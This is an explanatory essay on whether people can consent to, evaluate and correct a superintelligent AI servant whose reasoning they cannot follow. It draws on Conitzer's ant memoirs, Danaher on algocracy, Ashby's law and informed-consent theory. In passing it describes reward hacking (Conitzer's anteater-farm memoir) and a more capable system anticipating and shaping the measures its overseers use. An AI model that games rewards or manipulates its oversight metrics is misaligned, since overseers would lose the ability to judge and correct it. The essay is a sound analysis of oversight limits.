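# Whether consenting to and overseeing a superintelligent servant requires comparable intelligence

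## What it means to authorize, evaluate and correct a superintelligent servant

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built one yet. Much of the writing about superintelligence concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what the people it works for want. If alignment succeeds, people will have something like a superintelligent servant (the word implies nothing about the system's moral status). They will still have to instruct it, approve its larger projects and notice when something has gone wrong, perhaps without being able to follow its reasoning. Can people in that position be in charge? If not, would they have to raise their own intelligence first?

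In one hypothetical case, the residents of a river basin ask their superintelligent servant to end floods and water shortages. It proposes a forty-year plan that specifies which dams to remove and which to build, which crops to phase out, which valley to flood and where to move two towns. It predicts large benefits and gives a justification that no resident can follow. The servant hides nothing and will answer questions for as long as anyone asks, but the residents still have to approve or reject the plan.

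### Why alignment does not settle the matter

An aligned servant may seem to need no supervision, because it is trying to do what the residents want and is far better than they are at working out how. Their signature on the plan would then seem like a formality.

The servant cannot simply look up what the residents want, because hardly anyone in the basin has considered whether to give up a fishery now for security against drought in thirty years. People form such preferences as they learn about the options, and the residents cannot properly learn about these. If the servant asks them anyway, their answers will be about as good as their understanding. If it instead predicts what they would want if they understood, it has more or less made the decision itself. The residents also need evidence that the servant is aligned, both now and in year thirty, and gathering that evidence is already a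 form of oversight.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) answers the claim that alignment will make oversight obsolete mainly by arguing that the claim relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. That is a fair point about present systems, but it doesn't address the case where alignment has succeeded. Another of the paper's replies is more relevant to that case. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' outputs. If reliance on AI has dulled the raters' judgement, this training will increasingly reward the conditions that make oversight ineffective. Any servant that learns what people want from what they approve faces a similar problem, because it also learns from the mistakes they failed to notice.

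*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a more general argument. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public mandate, such as verifying compliance with treaties, and human institutions that keep the formal power to suspend or dissolve it. Rost grants that the system at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, then applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research and finds structural failures on four. Rost argues that this is because theories of legitimate government assume, without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that superior knowledge does not by itself confer a right to rule, so even a system that reliably knew best would leave open who should decide.

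The system in that argument holds binding authority, though, whereas a servant only submits a plan. This difference may do little to protect the residents. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not to let the score determine the sentence. Judges can treat the score as advice as long as they are able to form their own view. Nobody in the basin can form their own view of the servant's plan, so its recommendation is hard to distinguish from a decision.

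### Three tasks

"Being in charge" covers at least three jobs, and they don't call for the same knowledge.

To authorize an act is to permit it beforehand. A farmer who votes on the plan needs to know what she is agreeing to in terms that matter to her: that her land will be under water in year twelve, what she will get in return, how confident the servant is, and what happens if the basin refuses. She doesn't obviously need to know why the reservoir has to go there. (Philosophers dispute how much of this she must grasp for her consent to be valid, that is, for it to succeed in permitting what would otherwise wrong her.)

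Evaluating the plan means judging whether it is good or, later, whether it was. That takes a standard and something to compare against. By year twenty the residents can count floods without knowing any hydrology, but they can't observe what would have happened in the basin under another plan. Rost gives two reasons this comparison gets harder as the gap in ability widens. The system's interventions change the conditions used to estimate the alternative, and a system that models the world much better than its overseers do can anticipate and shape the measures they use to judge it. An aligned servant would presumably not game the flood count, but the residents still chose to count floods, and if they chose the wrong measure, the servant may be the only party able to tell.

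Correcting the servant means stopping it, reversing what it has done or changing its instructions. Ordering it to stop takes almost no understanding, but knowing when to do so and what will follow takes a good deal. If the residents halt the plan in year fifteen, with the old levees gone and the new wetlands half grown, they may get worse floods than if they had finished it or never begun. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor AI agents in real time and override them where necessary, and warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks might not work on software that acts too fast and in too many places at once. In a river basin, rollback can also be physically impossible, because once a valley has been flooded, nobody can bring back the farms that were there.

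Human institutions can often separate authorization, evaluation and correction without much damage. Legislators may find a central bank's reasoning obscure and still question its officials, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership. Rost argues that such checks stay independent only while the overseer (whoever evaluates the agent and can correct it) can judge its performance unaided, and that without this ability they weaken together. On this account, authorization and correction both depend on evaluation, because people who can't tell a good plan from a bad one will approve any plan and stop the agent at the wrong time. That seems right for correction. It is much less clear for authorization, since people often permit things they can't evaluate, and much of the disagreement about superintelligent servants is about whether people are entitled to do so.

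### Consenting to an act and consenting to the servant

Whether anyone may build a superintelligent servant is a question of consent, separate from the questions above about what it does once it exists. Rost notes that prominent researchers regard developing superintelligence without explicit, humanity-wide consent as an impermissible imposition, and that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development.

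The two kinds of consent differ in who must give them and what those people can know beforehand. The basin plan affects the people of the basin, who can at least look at how the servant's earlier projects turned out. Building a superintelligence exposes everyone, and they would have to decide before there was any record. Giving one consent also doesn't imply giving the other. A farmer who voted to build the servant has not agreed to lose her farm, and people who voted against building it can still validly accept an irrigation scheme from it.

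Consent to particular acts can also add up to an arrangement that nobody chose. Rost describes legislatures that see a superintelligence perform well in one domain and democratically vote to hand it another, until little remains for them to govern, even though they never voted on that outcome.

### Three ways to lose track of a plan

Why exactly can't the residents follow the justification? There are several possible reasons, and it matters which one applies.

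It may be too long or arrive too fast. It might run to four million pages, each of them ordinary reading for a competent hydrologist, and the residents would lack only the time to read them. Rost gives the milder example of a judge who writes a 200-page opinion. A diligent reader could in principle understand it, though with effort, because the judge and the reader have the same kind of mind.

Depth is a different obstacle. A patient team may check every step of a plan and find each one sound, yet nobody can hold enough of the steps in mind at once to see why they lead to this plan rather than another. If asked why the eastern dam must be removed before the western canal opens, the team could say only that this follows from forty thousand steps, all of which look fine.

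Or the residents may lack the concepts needed to understand the plan. It might depend on some joint property of soils, prices and migration that the servant has found useful but no human science has named. More time and more readers won't help until someone acquires the idea. Teaching might be enough for that, but it is an open question whether some ideas can't be taught to people at all.

In each case the result is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow the reasons for a decision even when the servant conceals none of them. Rost uses "opacity" more narrowly, for reasoning that people can't access because they lack the tools to interpret it, and uses "incomprehensibility" for reasoning that human minds could not follow even with full access. Better interpretability research might fix opacity in this narrower sense, and only incomprehensibility counts as a structural failure. The distinction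 is useful, but "incomprehensibility" covers both deep arguments and arguments that use concepts people lack, and the two may need different remedies. A team might break a deep argument into parts and summarize them in layers, but it can't do that with an argument whose terms it doesn't understand.

Research on scalable oversight, which seeks methods for a weaker overseer to supervise a more capable AI system, contains a similar ambiguity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, which is mostly about volume. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, which also involves depth and concepts.

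A demand for "comparable intelligence" could therefore mean parity in speed, in how much of an argument a mind can hold at once, or in the concepts it has. A mind can have one of these without the others. A human mind running a thousand times faster could read all four million pages and still not understand the unnamed property of soils and prices. A mind with all of the servant's concepts and an ordinary human reading speed would understand any page it reached, but could not finish reading them all in the forty years.

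### What people already approve unread

The volume of work is already making oversight difficult in software development. In *Cloud Next '26* (April 2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. It also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

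Neither company's figure proves that code is merged unread, since both describe engineers who approve or review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence, from 802 developers at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged). The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

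Reviewers who approved without comment may have read every line, but nearly a third of the pull requests had no human reviewer. This did the company no obvious harm. The rate at which developers reversed earlier changes stayed flat, though He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many kinds of defect. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in public code in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. This is weaker evidence of blind approval, because an unreviewed pull request may have been ignored rather than approved.

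Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected course and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the output, and they propose testing whether staff do. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They argue more broadly that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

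If so, these cases tell us little about depth or missing concepts. The engineers could presumably have understood most of these changes, given time. The cases do show that people who are able to understand the work may still not do so once it arrives fast enough and mostly turns out fine. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that this habit could lead people to accept as normal that those who are supposed to govern consequential decisions can't follow the logic behind them. Residents who had approved a thousand of their servant's small projects without understanding them would be out of practice when they had to judge the forty-year plan.

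### Five views

People disagree about what the residents should do with a plan they can't follow. Some think the residents cannot direct the servant at all, because approving a plan without understanding it leaves the judgement to the servant. Others reply that valid consent never required much understanding, so a resident who knows the stakes and is free to refuse can give it. Another proposal is to rely on experts, trustees and other AI systems, much as people already rely on engineers to certify a dam. A fourth argument, familiar from computer science, is that checking a result can take far less ability than producing it, so the residents might be able to test a plan they could never have written. And some conclude that people who want to stay in charge will have to enhance the speed, memory or reasoning of their own minds until they can follow what their servant proposes.

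## The view that people cannot direct what they cannot understand

On this view, the residents of the basin would be in charge of their servant in name only. Three independent arguments for it draw on a thought experiment about ants, a theory of legitimate government, and a theorem about regulators such as thermostats.

### Ants with human servants

A superintelligence would probably have options that nobody has thought of and that human concepts barely fit, which would make it hard to instruct. Nobody can give an example, because any example would be something a person had thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem by putting humans in the superintelligence's place and ants in ours. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to work for them. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand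 it, rather than looking after them as a kindly biologist would. Conitzer assumes that the alignment works technically and asks whether the ants would have reason to be happy with it. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters, and they do both well but do nothing else. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of infection and don't realize they should look for one, so they keep serving the surviving ants. Conitzer doesn't tie this memoir to a particular proposal, but its humans resemble an assistant that performs only the tasks its users can already describe.

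The humans of the second memoir are free to act as they like, and killing an anteater gives them deep satisfaction. So they farm anteaters across a large part of the land and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it is killed. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. People could have foreseen the outcomes in the usual cautionary tales, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms or understood them even if someone explained afterwards.

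In the next three memoirs, the humans work under limits that would rule out the farms, and a fungus kills the ants. In one, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but may act for the ants only in the old ways. They identify the fungus quickly but do nothing about it, and they have more time to study because there are fewer bridges to build. Conitzer thinks this could result from training an AI on demonstrations of what to do, or from forbidding it to act on theories that people can't understand. In another, the humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease. This resembles proposals for an AI that only answers questions, and Conitzer cites "Scientist AI", a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, as a detailed version. In the third and most permissive, the humans may act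 on their own theories, provided that the ants could recognize each action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. But they may not make an antifungal, because it is too far beyond anything an ant could recognize, and many colonies collapse.

In the sixth memoir, the humans may not alter a short list of things the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill, but they decide everything else. They fill Mars with laboratories, put other planets to work on defending the ants, and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants are very safe, but they never leave Earth, because a hill on another planet would have to be slightly different. The equivalent in AI would be to protect what people care about most from change and let the system decide the rest.

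In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The narrator, an engineer, accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decided that the ants would probably like this, though its members disagreed. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour. Conitzer connects this with approaches in which an AI starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns them by observing people. He doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand the options would no longer be the same creatures. If the Council falls back on maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it is mostly following its own opinion of what is good for ants.

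The fungus and the spaceships are different kinds of failure. Ants facing the fungus presumably want the colony to survive, but they can't recognize an antifungal as a way to achieve that. If they let the humans use any means at all, the colony lives, but they have also permitted anteater farms, which they can't rule out because they can't conceive of them. With the spaceships, the ants have no view about the end, so the humans have no goal to serve until they supply one themselves.

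How much of this applies to people depends on the size of the gap in understanding, since people, unlike ants, can ask many questions. Conitzer doubts the reply that a superintelligence may not end up very far beyond human understanding. He also suspects that many alignment researchers implicitly have lesser systems in mind, such as an AI that is faster or better at engineering than people but understands less than they do in other ways. He thinks their work makes good sense for such systems. He allows that people might settle for an outcome like one in the memoirs, such as the sixth, which doesn't seem so terrible, at least for the ants, as long as people admit what they are giving up.

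Conitzer also suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a solution to it would also yield solutions to every other problem in the class. Aligning a superintelligence really well would then require the ability to resolve all the problems of philosophy. His main example is moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong independent of what anyone thinks. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover those facts unaided, and people might be more comfortable leaving matters to it. If it is false, there are no such facts to fill the gaps in people's instructions. His second example is whether an outsider can know what it is like to be human, and he says that other philosophical problems are easy to connect to alignment. Two examples don't show that alignment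 involves all of philosophy, so the claim is better read as a warning about difficulty than as a result. Conitzer also points out that computer scientists often find decent approximate solutions to problems they can't solve efficiently in full.

Moral realism would in any case be an odd defence of human direction, because it gives people a reason to trust the superintelligence's judgement over their own. Conitzer notes that people might not like its conclusions. He asks whether they would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity die out in favour of a society of lizards.

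All of this assumes what Conitzer calls "no cyborgs and no biohacking", meaning that people may talk to the AI and use it as a tool, but their brains stay roughly as they are. He therefore argues only that unenhanced people would struggle to direct a superintelligence, and leaves open whether enhanced people would do any better.

### Rule by those who know best

Even if the servant overcame all this and knew which plan was best for the basin, David Estlund's point that superior knowledge confers no right to rule would still apply. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, extends it from experts to algorithms. He starts from an argument that Estlund presents as a trap for anyone who thinks that good results are what make a government legitimate. In Danaher's reconstruction it runs as follows:

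1. Some outcomes are right or wrong regardless of the procedure that produced them, and people should judge the legitimacy of public procedures by those outcomes.
2. Every society contains a group that is better than everyone else at knowing what the right outcomes are.
3. If there is such a group, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when it has all or most of the authority.
4. So public decisions are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in that group.

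Estlund calls rule by such a group epistocracy, and he rejects it. He argues that good outcomes are not enough to justify a procedure that coerces people. The procedure must also be justifiable to them by reasons they can access and understand. Experts can easily fail this test. They may know more than they can put into words, or be able to explain themselves only to one another. People may also have forgotten why they began deferring to the experts.

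Nothing in Estlund's objection requires the expert to be a person. Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government organized around computer algorithms that shape and limit how people can take part. People might well adopt such a system because it gets better results, just as they might defer to experts, and he argues that the cost is the same:

5. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
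6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
7. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Openness doesn't solve this problem. Danaher distinguishes opacity from hiddenness, the collection and use of people's data without their knowledge. Disclosure and consent go a long way towards curing hiddenness, which violates people's privacy and their control of their own information. Opacity undermines people's standing as participants in decisions that bind them. A government could publish every line of code and every record it used and still leave citizens unable to see why it decided as it did. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by trade secrets and finds that both hinder giving reasons, though only complexity is at issue in the basin.

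Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse that uses what the company calls chaotic storage. Older warehouses kept books with books and furniture with furniture, so workers could figure out where things were. Under chaotic storage, an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, and workers fill orders by following routes it plots. This system wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers know what it is for, and most would probably agree that the purpose is sensible, but they can't find a book without it. Danaher fears that public decisions will come to depend on algorithms in the same way, through small steps that are each justified by their results.

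Danaher thinks people need to understand more than a system's general rationale, though not in very fine detail. He considers an algorithm that selects taxpayers for investigation. Citizens might know that it picks out those most likely to be evading tax but know nothing about the factors it uses. He thinks a state that treats its citizens as moral equals owes them a chance to examine and dispute the factors that lead it to act against them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that the public needs reasons it can understand, but that nobody has to be able to analyze every output in detail.

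The servant might still offer an explanation at this middle level, such as that the eastern dam must be removed because it traps the silt that the lower fields need. The residents could argue with that. But they would also have to know whether it was the real reason or only the closest approximation they could understand, and they can't read the full justification, which could settle the question. Danaher sees a similar problem with legal rights to human review. Review achieves little if the system's workings can't be put into human terms. Even if they can, most citizens will still depend on specialists to explain them, so rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts again.

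Danaher thinks both results and procedures matter to legitimacy, so he would weigh a loss of comprehension against benefits such as fewer tax cheats or a better electricity grid. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Premise 5, that legitimate procedures *must* allow comprehension, is stronger than this weighing supports. On his own account, a sufficiently good plan might be worth adopting even if the people it binds can't understand it.

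Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when the opaque government goes on to violate the public's rights or its rulers' obligations. When an official won't explain why she refused someone a permit, for example, her silence matters because the applicant can't appeal or tell whether she took a bribe. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate will therefore need a new argument for it.

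It seems plausible that opacity matters because of what it leads to. The other half of the reply is less convincing for a servant, because the people who adopt the servant's plan do have obligations. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. They count this as a weighty reason against opaque systems. If they are right, a town council that imposes a plan it can't explain may wrong the people it displaces, whether or not the software can wrong anyone. Volkov's argument is stronger when an algorithm's decisions affect the public without a human adopting them first.

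### Ashby's law

Danaher's argument concerns the right to decide. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to show that people would be unable to control such a servant even if nobody disputed their right to. Ashby presented this theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a founding text of the study of control in animals and machines. "Variety" means the number of different states or actions that something has.

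Suppose a reservoir keeper controls a single gate, which he can open or close. Eight kinds of weather can arrive, and for either gate position, each kind produces a different water level. The keeper wants as few different levels as possible, ideally one, but he can't get below four. With eight kinds of weather and two positions, he must use at least one position for four or more kinds, and those produce at least four different levels. He gets exactly four if the four levels he gets with the gate open are the same four that he gets with it closed.

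In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus that of responses. Here, that is three bits minus one, or two bits. The keeper would need eight responses to hold the water at a single level. Ashby stresses that the law is a fact about tables of numbers and does not depend on experiment, so no new machine could break it.

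The argument about AI treats the servant as a source of disturbances that its overseers must counteract. The servant can produce an enormous number of different plans and its overseers have only a few responses, so most of the variation in its plans reaches the world unchecked. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Ashby's law of requisite variety in discussing whether anyone could control a superintelligence. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which is about software agents inside companies, uses the law to argue against the idea that people can oversee such agents without help. Both also cite a later theorem by Conant and Ashby, which holds that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem seems much closer to requiring understanding. How much it requires depends on how many of the system's states call for different responses, since the regulator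 can ignore differences that wouldn't change what it does.

One of Ashby's exercises shows how large the shortfall can be. A general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him sixty letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the ten million he would need for complete regulation. His orders, dictated at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, come to 360,000 bits a day.

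Generals do win battles, though, which points to a weakness in the argument. A general needs only to avoid losing, not to hold the enemy to one exact outcome. Ashby defines successful regulation as keeping outcomes within an acceptable set, such as the range of body temperatures at which an animal survives. If all four of the keeper's water levels are safe, two responses are enough. An overseer who can tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones may likewise need very few responses, however many plans there are.

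The bound also depends on the assumption that, under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Ashby also works out what happens when they don't. If each level appears four times in each column of the keeper's table, because four kinds of weather produce it, then eight kinds of weather and two responses may leave just one level. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this effect buffering. They warn that a popular version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it, is not true in general. A bacterium, for example, can only move at random more or less, yet this is enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

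The overseer can also use another regulator. Ashby describes a controller who chooses the target and a separate regulator that obeys the controller and deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without responding to any disturbances. An aligned servant would be the regulator, the floods would be the disturbance, and the residents would only have to say what they wanted. *The CASE Framework* describes a more modest version for companies, in which machines absorb the variety while people set the limits and answer for the consequences. Whether the servant counts as a disturbance or as the regulator depends on whether it is aligned, which no one can determine from Ashby's law.

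Ashby's law also doesn't account for how hard it is to choose the right response. A yes or no is a single bit, but getting it right might take a lifetime of study. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, given how it makes decisions, and holds that only what it will do counts towards the variety that Ashby's law requires. Overseers who have a stop switch but don't know when to use it have less variety than a list of their powers suggests.

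### What this means for the basin

A veto breaks Ashby's condition completely. Refusing any plan the servant proposes leaves the basin as it was, so every entry in the "refuse" column is the same. The residents can therefore block all of the servant's variety by refusing, but they keep their floods. Once work has begun, the condition starts to hold again, because stopping in year fifteen leaves a different half-finished landscape for each plan they might have approved, and perhaps for each month in which they might stop. Stopping is then no longer a single safe response, and the residents would need a range of repairs and some way to choose among them. The law therefore gives them little reason to doubt their control before they sign, but more reason afterwards.

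Conitzer's ant analogy fits some parts of the plan better than others. The residents know what a flood, a farm and a town are, and they can say which losses they won't accept. They would have more trouble directing anything that depends on the property of soils, prices and migration that no science has named. They could forbid the servant to act on that property, as the ants in effect forbade the antifungal, and live with more floods than necessary. Or they could allow it and list the results they refuse to accept, knowing that the list can't include a harm they have no word for. Either way they would be giving real directions, but as the servant drew further ahead of them, they would give up more benefits or be less protected from harm.

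Danaher's argument is strongest for the people in the valley. If the towns downstream outvote them, the council will flood their farms by force, and the only reason it can give is that the servant predicts large benefits. Danaher finds such a coarse rationale inadequate even for a tax audit, and these people would lose their homes. If every household in the valley agreed to go, there would be no coercion and most of his objection would no longer apply. It would then matter a great deal whether people can validly agree to a plan whose reasons they don't understand.

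## The view that valid consent needs little understanding

Doctors and medical researchers have long faced a version of the valley households' problem, because they need permission from people who often misunderstand what they are permitting. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* describes a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the trial treatment had already been proved the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognize that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

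Official guidelines on research ethics use the same list for what researchers must disclose and what participants must understand. If the guidelines are right, many of these patients never gave valid consent, and experimenting on competent adults without it is a serious wrong. Yet research carried on much as before, without the outcry one would expect. Millum and Bromwich also describe an expert panel that agreed on what people need to understand before joining biobank research, which uses stored samples. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood everything on the list, even after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn those people away.

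This reaction may just be complacency, but it could also be a sign that valid consent requires less understanding than the guidelines claim. If so, the residents might be able to authorize a plan they can't understand. Suppose the basin requires the owner's signature before anyone can flood a farm, so that the towns can't outvote the valley. What would a farmer there have to understand for her signature to count?

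### How much a person must grasp

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave an influential and demanding account of valid consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They hold that valid consent has to be an autonomous act, so the person must understand what she is agreeing to, including its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. The philosopher Tom Dougherty notes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that on this account she doesn't have to learn these things from the person seeking her consent, since a surgeon who needs an operation, for example, may already know them.

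Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that someone else's judgement can sometimes stand in for a trial participant's understanding. According to Bromwich's reconstruction of his argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (2014), understanding is valuable because it lets people protect their own interests. If a trial is past its earliest phase of testing, an ethics committee has approved it, and its benefits to the participant herself outweigh its risks to her, then her interests are safe whether or not she understands this. Her consent can therefore be valid even if she misjudges the balance of risks and benefits. Sreenivasan still expects her to know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to her, such as injections.

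Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify. Even a trial that compares two good treatments usually involves extra scans, biopsies or lumbar punctures, which add risk and don't help the patient. In the few studies that benefit participants overall, people who believe that the study serves their own care are right, so they aren't making the mistake that the argument is meant to excuse. She also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that ignorant consent should be treated the same way as ignorant refusal. A person who refuses an operation out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her. If she agrees out of ignorance and the surgeon operates, he has cut into her body without real permission.

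Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require much less understanding than Faden and Beauchamp do, and they don't rely on a favourable balance of risks. They think a person has to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They illustrate this with a case called Misconceived Consent. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, agrees to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine after his oncologist explains the most important points and gives him a form that describes the risks. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised to hear there are any, since he had assumed the vaccine was safe because she is a doctor. On this account his consent can still be valid, because he knew he was letting her give him an experimental injection and she hid nothing from him.

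Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of the story to explain why Miguel doesn't have to understand the risks. In one, the vaccine has a risk that no scientist knows about. In the other, the oncologist knows about the risk but doesn't tell him. Miguel understands the same facts in both, but his consent seems valid only in the version where nobody knew, so his understanding can't explain the difference. They conclude that the oncologist's silence invalidates his consent because it gives her control over a decision that belongs to him.

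In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) had already applied this idea to a 1963 experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. Researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and described the injection as a skin test. They left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum call this fraudulent disclosure, despite the kind motive. Someone who asks for consent may not withhold a fact that she knows and has reason to believe would affect the answer, except in unusual cases, such as when the fact is private information about someone else.

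Understanding what one is consenting to is complicated because any act has many true descriptions. In the case that Millum and Bromwich call Big Needle, Vincent agrees to let his doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin kind used to draw blood, but she means a gun needle, which is so much wider that he would have refused if he had known. Millum and Bromwich think his consent covers the most specific category that both of them had in mind. On their view, he has agreed to the gun needle if he took her to mean a medical needle of any sort, even if he has never heard of a gun needle, but his consent is invalid if he took her to mean a thin one, because communication has failed.

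Dougherty agrees that whoever asks for consent must make reasonable efforts to inform, but doesn't think this is always enough. In one of his examples, a refugee lies trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic who doesn't share her language gestures that he could pull her out, and she gives a thumbs-up. Pulling her out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free her safely later, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill her before they arrive. The medic has no way to convey any of this, so he hasn't withheld anything, yet her thumbs-up doesn't seem to permit him to take the risk. Dougherty infers that a person must also understand the major risks, the benefits and the alternatives. He calls this context understanding.

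Dougherty is less sure about description understanding, a grasp of the basic nature of the act, which the other accounts take for granted. Suppose Taylor asks to surprise Cameron by doing something unannounced, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented without knowing to what. One reply is that Cameron has a rough class of surprises in mind, which would explain why the permission doesn't extend to a punch. This reply is harder to apply if Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl, and Cameron had no idea this was possible. Dougherty leans towards the view that consent still requires some grasp of the act, but he finds the dispute finely balanced.

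### What each account makes of the plan

Suppose the farmer knows what she will lose, what she will get in return, and what the servant predicts for the basin with and without the plan. She doesn't know why her valley must be given up rather than the next one.

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, her consent probably falls short. She understands the purpose of the plan and her own loss, but she knows the alternatives only by their names and predicted results. Someone who thinks valid consent needs little understanding could reply that patients choose between drugs without knowing any pharmacology, and that she too needs only the predicted results. This reply seems fair if she has an independent reason to believe the predictions.

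Sreenivasan's argument might cover a shopkeeper downstream who gets fewer floods and gives up nothing, because the plan is in his interests whether or not he understands it. It covers the farmer only if the compensation leaves her better off than she would have been without the plan, since other people's gains don't count.

Millum and Bromwich would accept her signature most readily. She knows that she is permitting the council to flood her land, she knows how to refuse, and the servant hides nothing from her. Its reasons for choosing her valley don't change what she is permitting. Millum and Bromwich point out that people can similarly lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

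Dougherty's account requires more, but the servant could probably supply it. He allows that people can take on a risk whose nature they can't grasp if they know roughly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The servant might tell the farmer that she faces a one-in-fifty chance of a harm about as bad as losing every second harvest, from a cause it can't explain to her, and she could then accept or refuse the risk.

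It seems right to require fairly little understanding for permission, since otherwise nobody could join a trial of a drug whose side effects are still unknown. But the farmer's consent can be valid even if she was unwise to sign. Millum and Bromwich give the example of Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would implant a device in his brain. Billy may have understood enough to consent, but they argue that it may still be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and that duty gets stronger as the stakes rise. The farmer could be in a similar position even if she listened to every word. She has authorized the loss of her farm, so flooding it won't wrong her, but she has no way to evaluate the plan she agreed to.

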